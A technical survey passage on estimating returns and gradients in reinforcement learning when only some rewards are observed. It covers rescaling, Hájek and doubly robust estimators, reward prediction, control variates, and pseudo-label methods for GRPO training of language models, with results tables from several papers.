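Suppose the mean reward is μ and the learner sees a fraction p of the rewards over n visits. Once it has seen several, averaging only those rewards lowers the variance by about μ²(1/p − 1)/n compared with averaging the rescaled rewards over all visits. For the grader's scores, with mean 10 and variance 1, this lowers the variance at p = 0.1 from 910/n to about 10/n. If the reward is always the same, seeing it once is enough to learn its value, while the average of rescaled rewards at p = 0.1 still has a standard deviation of 3% of the reward after 10,000 visits.

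Survey statisticians know this method as the Hájek estimator. It divides the Horvitz–Thompson total by an estimate, from the same sample, of the number of units:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i m_i r_i / p_i}{\sum_i m_i / p_i}$$

When every p_i is the same, p cancels and leaves the plain average of the seen rewards, so the learner doesn't need to know p. Dividing by the observed share of seen rewards gives the same average. If the rates differ, the learner needs their ratios, and the estimate has a small bias that shrinks as n grows.

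In a long episode the agent may never visit the same state twice, but the learner can still apply the idea to the whole episode by multiplying the average seen reward by the number of steps. With 100 rewards of 1, this gives exactly 100 whenever the learner has seen at least one reward. With 50 rewards of 0 and 50 of 2, at p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the mask noise is about 32, compared with 42 for rescaling. If the whole return of 100 arrives in one reward at the end, the standard deviation is about 318, compared with 300 for rescaling.

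If the learner estimates an episode's return by multiplying the mean of the rewards it sees by the number of steps, T, it has no estimate when it sees none. At p = 0.1, this happens in 35% of 10-step episodes but in only 1 in 38,000 episodes of 100 steps. If the learner records a return of 0 in those cases, the average return of the 10-step episodes is 35% too low, and an agent that should finish quickly may learn to take longer. Dividing the estimates by 1 − (1 − p)^T, the chance of seeing at least one of T rewards, corrects this.

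### Choosing the steps

A trainer who controls the mask can fix the number of seen rewards instead of correcting for it afterwards. The noise in the whole episode's return then comes only from the spread of the rewards. This helps the policy gradient less, because the gradient multiplies each reward by a different sum of scores, so its terms differ even when the rewards are equal.

The following table comes from a direct calculation for the earlier example, with 100 rewards of 1, no discounting and one reward in ten seen. F is again the variance of one score.

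| How the learner sees and weights rewards | Mask noise of the gradient |
|---|---|
| Independent tosses, divided by p | 45,450F |
| Independent tosses, divided by the episode's observed share | about 17,000F |
| Exactly 10 of the 100 steps | 15,150F |
| One random step in each block of 10 | 1,650F |

Blocks do so well because neighbouring rewards multiply nearly the same sum of scores, so it hardly matters which of them the learner sees. Each reward still has a 1-in-10 chance of being seen, so the gradient stays unbiased. The trainer also doesn't need to know the episode's length in advance. But like fixing the number of seen steps, using blocks doesn't help when a sensor fails at random or when the only reward comes at the end of the episode.

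### Using predicted rewards everywhere

A reward model can use rewards from similar states as well as identical ones. In their masking experiments, Romoff and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the reward and used its predictions in place of the recorded rewards. With a table instead of a network, the prediction is the average of N past rewards, and they show that this cuts the reward's contribution to the variance of the critic's target by a factor of N.

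The next table gives their simulated robots' scores with predicted rewards, and plain PPO's scores in brackets. The network's inputs were the state, the action and the next state.

| p | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,379 (1,613) | 1,946 (1,675) | 2,258 (1,692) | −11.8 (−8.4) |
| 0.2 | 1,283 (1,293) | 1,756 (1,721) | 2,187 (1,655) | −16.7 (−10.8) |
| 0.1 | 1,148 (1,239) | 1,754 (1,024) | 2,228 (680) | −25.2 (−15.6) |
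| 0.05 | 593 (98) | 1,863 (1,032) | 1,384 (601) | −44.3 (−53.3) |

Predictions helped most where the mask had lowered scores the most. On Walker2d at p = 0.05, the score was 967 with a network that used only the state, 1,728 with one that used the state and action, and 1,384 with one that used all three inputs. At moderate rates, the predictions often made no difference to scores or lowered them.

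Romoff and colleagues compared each score with the better of plain PPO and PPO with reward prediction as an extra training task. The average gain was close to zero for p between 0.2 and 0.4, 59% at p = 0.1 and 105% at p = 0.05. The 105% average includes a gain of 83% on Reacher, where the trained arm still did slightly worse than one that moves at random. When every reward was visible, using predictions lowered the scores by about 8% on average.

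Predicted rewards helped the Atari agents more consistently. At p = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.25, agents using them kept on average 90%, 72% and 36% of the unmasked agent's improvement over random play, compared with 77%, 56% and 21% for plain A2C. On Seaquest, however, predicted rewards lowered the score from 1,196 to 746 at p = 0.7.

The network's predictions may have suffered because it was trained on every step, with unseen rewards recorded as zero. It therefore learned to predict p·r instead of r. At p = 0.05, 19 of every 20 targets were zeros from the mask. Romoff and colleagues suspect that this imbalance is why the method often failed to help. Training the network only on seen rewards would remove those zeros.

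The main risk is bias. A network that takes only the state as input predicts the same reward for every action in that state. Reacher's reward includes a penalty that depends on the action, and with a state-only network the arm scored −99.9 even when every reward was visible, compared with −6.5 for plain PPO. An untrained network can also make training diverge, as happened in some runs, so the researchers blended its predictions with recorded rewards for roughly the first fifth of training.

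More episodes do not reduce this bias unless they also improve the model. Suppose a model predicts 1.05 for each of 100 rewards of 1, making its predicted return 5 too high. At p = 0.1, a single rescaled return has a standard deviation of 30, but the average has a standard deviation of 5 over 36 episodes and 0.3 over 10,000. The model's error stays at 5 however many episodes are averaged. Training can also increase the bias, because the agent learns to favor whatever the model overrates.

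### Correcting the prediction

A learner can combine a prediction r̂ with rescaling by applying the mask only to the prediction's error:

$$\tilde{r} = \hat{r} + \frac{m\,(r - \hat{r})}{p}$$

An unseen reward becomes r̂. A seen one becomes r̂ plus the error divided by p. The average is r̂ + (r − r̂) = r however bad the prediction is, and the mask noise is

$$\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r - \hat{r})^2\bigr]$$

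Rescaling is the case r̂ = 0, and subtracting 10 from the grader's scores before masking is the case r̂ = 10. If r̂ is the average of the seen rewards from the same state and action, the corrections add up to zero and the result is the Hájek estimator.

Suppose the true reward is 1, the model predicts 0.9 and p is 0.1. The recorded reward is 1.9 when seen and 0.9 when unseen, and the variance is 0.09, compared with 9 without the prediction. Predictions with errors larger than the rewards increase the variance. If the model predicts 3, the variance is 36.

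The same substitution works in the policy gradient, where (r_k − r̂_k)² replaces r_k² in the formula for mask noise. This removes noise that a baseline usually does not. In the 100-step example with a baseline 10% too low at every step, predictions of 0.9 cut the mask noise from 45,450F to 455F. Reducing the variance of the averaged gradient to 1,000F then takes about 4 episodes and 38 labels at p = 0.1. Plain rescaling takes 49 episodes and 488 labels, and seeing every reward takes 3.4 episodes and 338 labels.

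The prediction may depend on the action, the next state or anything else in the trajectory, because the mask is independent of all of them. An ordinary baseline for the return can't depend on the action or anything after it. The learner must fix the prediction before it draws the mask. Otherwise, a network could memorize the seen rewards and make no error on them, so every correction would be zero and the unseen steps would keep their biased predictions. Training the reward model only on earlier batches avoids this.

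The formula comes from doubly robust estimation, also called augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimation. It is doubly robust because its average is right if either the observation rate or the prediction is right. If the learner uses p = 0.08 when the true value is 0.1, rescaling alone gives an average of 1.25 for a reward of 1. The formula with a prediction of 0.9 gives 1.025.

### How much to trust the prediction

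The learner can also multiply the prediction r̂ by a weight λ. The estimate is still correct on average for any λ fixed in advance, and the mask noise is smallest at λ = E[r·r̂]/E[r̂²]. If the predictions are twice as large as they should be, the best λ is one half.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of this method called prediction-powered inference. It estimates an average from L labelled examples and U unlabelled ones:

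$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \hat{r}_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (r_j - \lambda \hat{r}_j)$$

Setting λ = 0 gives the average of the labels alone, so the best λ can never do worse than that average. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the best λ is larger when predictions and labels vary together more closely, and when the predictions vary less. But a learner has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and when there are very few, a poor estimate can cancel the gain.

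With the best weight λ on the predictions, the variance is 1 − ρ²·U/(U + L) times that of the labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and labels, and U and L are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled examples. If one example in ten is labelled, using the predictions reduces the variance as much as having 3.7 times as many labels when ρ is 0.9, and 1.3 times as many when ρ is 0.5.

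When each episode has just one reward, a good prediction of that reward can reduce the number of labels needed, which plain rescaling can never do. At p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, estimating the average reward with such a prediction takes 2.7 times as many episodes as with full observation but only 0.27 times as many labels.

Labelling can also concentrate on the cases a model is likely to get wrong. Ma and Candès learn a labelling probability for each case from the model's uncertainty, and divide each correction by that probability. When they estimated how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between older and younger patients, their method needed about a third as many labels as random labelling without predictions.

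For a simple average, the noise is smallest when the labelling probability is proportional to the typical size of the prediction's error. Suppose the error is 0.1 on half of the steps and 1 on the other half, and the trainer can label 10% of steps. Labelling every step with the same 10% probability gives a mask noise of 4.5. Labelling in proportion to the error, at rates of 1.8% and 18%, gives 2.5. This method is risky when the model is confident and wrong, because a large error then gets a tiny labelling probability, and the rare correction, divided by that probability, is very large.

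### Predict and correct in bandits

In bandits, an arm's past losses can be used to predict its next loss. Mitra and Gopalan use their average. The learner has not seen all of them, so it keeps a small random sample of those it has seen and averages that instead. It then corrects the prediction as above, replacing p with the fraction of rounds in which it may look.

The regret then depends on how much losses vary instead of how large they are. Let Q* be the sum of squared differences between the best arm's losses and their average. If each look reveals the losses of all K arms, and the learner may look in n of T rounds, the regret is of order

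$$\sqrt{\frac{Q^* \, T \log K}{n}}$$

provided that (n/T)·Q* is large enough. Q* can be of order T at most, in which case the formula gives back the usual T√((log K)/n). For bandits in which a look reveals only the chosen arm's loss, the bound is of order √(Q*TK/n) up to logarithmic factors. Mitra and Gopalan prove lower bounds that match the dependence on n and on the variation of the losses.

In their example, Q* and n are both near √T, and the regret falls from order T^(3/4) to order √T. But the constants are large. With 10 arms and a million rounds, their theorem gives a bound of about 26 million for this example, although the regret can't exceed one million. The result therefore shows how fast regret grows in very long runs but gives no practical guarantee for shorter ones.

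### Correcting the whole gradient

The learner can apply the same correction to an entire gradient. In *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) combine a few episodes from a real environment, where data is hard to collect, with many from a simulator. They start some of the simulated episodes from the same states as the real ones and choose actions so that the real and simulated gradients are correlated. The difference between them corrects the average gradient from a much larger set of simulated episodes.

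A quantity subtracted and added back in this way is called a control variate. The estimate is unbiased for the expensive environment however inaccurate the simulator is. Across 20 random seeds per setting, this was the only method compared that consistently beat training on the expensive data alone when the simulator's physics was moderately wrong. It could also remain effective when the simulator's reward was the negative of the true one, because a negative λ turns that reward into an accurate prediction.

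Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, use a simulator to train a critic. They prove that the estimated gradient of the critic's loss is unbiased and that, with the best λ, its variance is no higher than with real data alone. They also point out that the simulator can't remove the variance caused by randomness in the real next states, because it draws its own next states at random.

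Reward prediction has a similar limit, although neither study involves hidden rewards. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal chance and nothing in the trajectory indicates which, the best prediction is 0.5. Using that prediction lowers the mask noise from 0.5·(1/p − 1) to 0.25·(1/p − 1), and no model can lower it further.

### Filling in the missing values

A learner can also fill in the missing values and train on them as if they were real, without a correction. In multiple imputation, it draws several plausible values for each gap instead of one. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* does this for missing states and assumes that all rewards are visible. The method keeps K versions of the recent past, each with different guesses, and makes K updates with a learning rate of α/K each. When the guesses disagree, the updates spread over different states and each has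 less effect.

Drawing several values for each missing reward would bring little benefit. The Q-learning target is linear in the reward, so averaging K draws gives the predicted mean plus some extra noise. The paper's warning about feedback still applies. If the learner adds its guesses to the data it uses to make later guesses, they can appear to support the model that generated them.

This danger is greater in language-model training, where researchers often fill in missing reference answers. The program treats the model's most common answer to such a question as correct, and GRPO rewards the answers that agree with this pseudo-label.

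Suppose five of eight answers to a question give the same wrong result and the other three are correct. With the true label, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. With the pseudo-label, the signs reverse, so the update makes the wrong answer more common and the next vote more lopsided.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, observed this loop in three Qwen3 models. Performance on mathematics rose and then fell quickly, and the pseudo-labels were becoming less accurate before the fall. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels kept training stable. Several methods use a small number of true labels to decide which pseudo-labels to trust.

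### Pseudo-labels with a tenth of the labels

In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) track how often the model's answers to each question match its label or pseudo-label in each epoch of training. Their method, TraPO, keeps an unlabelled question if its history resembles the average history of the labelled ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

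| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled questions, best of four methods | 38.3 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, best simple mixture | 40.0 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 |

TraPO matched full supervision with about a tenth of the labels. But training on those 4,000 labels alone came within 2.4 points of full supervision, so the other 41,000 added little on this task. In the paper's results table, TraPO is behind full supervision on two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC, although the abstract reports that TraPO beat it on every benchmark.

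Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, instead use the model's internal activity at the last token of each answer. Their method learns from labelled questions which directions in that activity go with correct and incorrect answers. It trusts a pseudo-label if the activity for the majority answers points in the "correct" direction and the activity for the others does not. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 10% of the questions labelled and again averaged the results over mathematics benchmarks.

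| Method | Labelled questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | none | 42.7 |
| Majority vote | 10% | 43.2 |
| TraPO | 10% | 43.8 |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9 |
| Full supervision | 100% | 46.7 |

GeoMin reached 44.2% with 1% of the labels, 46.9% with 5% and 48.4% with 20%. On general reasoning tests outside mathematics, it scored 69.5% with 10% of the labels, slightly below the 70.0% reached with full supervision. TraPO kept only 12.3% of the questions whose pseudo-labels were right, which may explain its small gain here. GeoMin kept 88.5% of them, but about one in ten of the pseudo-labels it accepted was wrong.

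GeoMin's win over full supervision doesn't mean that pseudo-labels are better than true ones. In its first stage, GeoMin trains only on labelled questions and triples the advantages for those where correct and incorrect answers look alike inside the network. Leaving out the second stage, which adds the unlabelled questions, lowers the score by only 1.7 points, so a tenth of the labels with this extra weighting gives about 46.2%. The fully supervised model was trained without the extra weighting, so a fair test would use it for both models.

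*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes both methods in a shared software framework and again reports that using 10% of the labels beat full supervision. The three papers come largely from the same researchers, so this is not independent confirmation.

Wang and colleagues choose which questions to label. They measure the value of a label by the distance between the advantages it produces and those from the pseudo-label. In the example with three correct answers outvoted by five wrong ones, the distance is 5.7. If all eight answers are wrong, the true label makes every advantage zero and the distance is 2.8. Labelling the questions with the largest distances worked better than labelling at random, but computing the distance requires the label.

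Their practical method therefore trains two small classifiers, one to predict whether a pseudo-label is right and one to predict the distance if it is wrong. It keeps the pseudo-labels that look reliable, requests true labels for the doubtful questions with the largest predicted distances, and drops the rest. With 20% of the questions labelled, twice the share in the other experiments, it consistently beat majority voting and came much closer to full supervision.

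All of these methods give up the guarantee of unbiasedness. They mix true rewards with pseudo-rewards and never divide by the chance of getting a label, so the average update can be wrong by an unknown amount. Predict-and-correct could restore the guarantee. If A holds the advantages of a question's answers under the true label and Ã those under the pseudo-label, a trainer who labels random questions could use

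$$\tilde{A} + \frac{m\,(A - \tilde{A})}{p}$$

The mask noise is (1/p − 1) times the square of Wang and colleagues' distance. Correcting the finished advantages also prevents GRPO's normalization from cancelling the factor 1/p. Suppose p is 0.1 and each group has eight answers, some correct and some incorrect. If one pseudo-label in ten is wrong and reverses all the advantages in its group, the calculated mask noise is about 29 per question, compared with 72 for rescaling the true advantages without pseudo-labels.

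### When a reward's value affects whether it is seen

When high rewards are missing more often than low ones, a reward model trained on the seen rewards has the same bias they do. Predict-and-correct also fails, because both the rate it divides by and its prediction are wrong.

The next-state method of Wei and colleagues can still work if the probabilities of the next states differ enough between reward values. For problems with finitely many states and reward values, they show that a suitable fill-in function exists if the matrix of these probabilities, with one row per reward value, has rank equal to the number of reward values. A reward with five possible values therefore needs at least five possible next states.

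The table compares the methods for a mask that does not depend on the reward.

| Method | Assumption | Bias | Variance from the mask | Failure case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | Known p | None | (1/p − 1)·E[r²] per reward | Small p, or rewards far from zero |
| Average seen rewards | Repeated visits, equal rates | None once a reward is seen | About (1/p − 1)σ²/n for n visits | States the agent rarely revisits |
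| See one step per block | Trainer chooses the steps | None | Depends on differences within a block | One reward at the end |
| Predict everywhere | Accurate reward model | The model's average error | Only through the model's training data | Agent exploits overrated actions |
| Predict and correct | Known p, prediction fixed before the mask | None | (1/p − 1)·E[(r − r̂)²] per reward | Errors larger than the rewards |
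| Pseudo-labels | Majority usually right, or errors detectable | Unknown | No factor of 1/p | Wrong majorities reinforce themselves |
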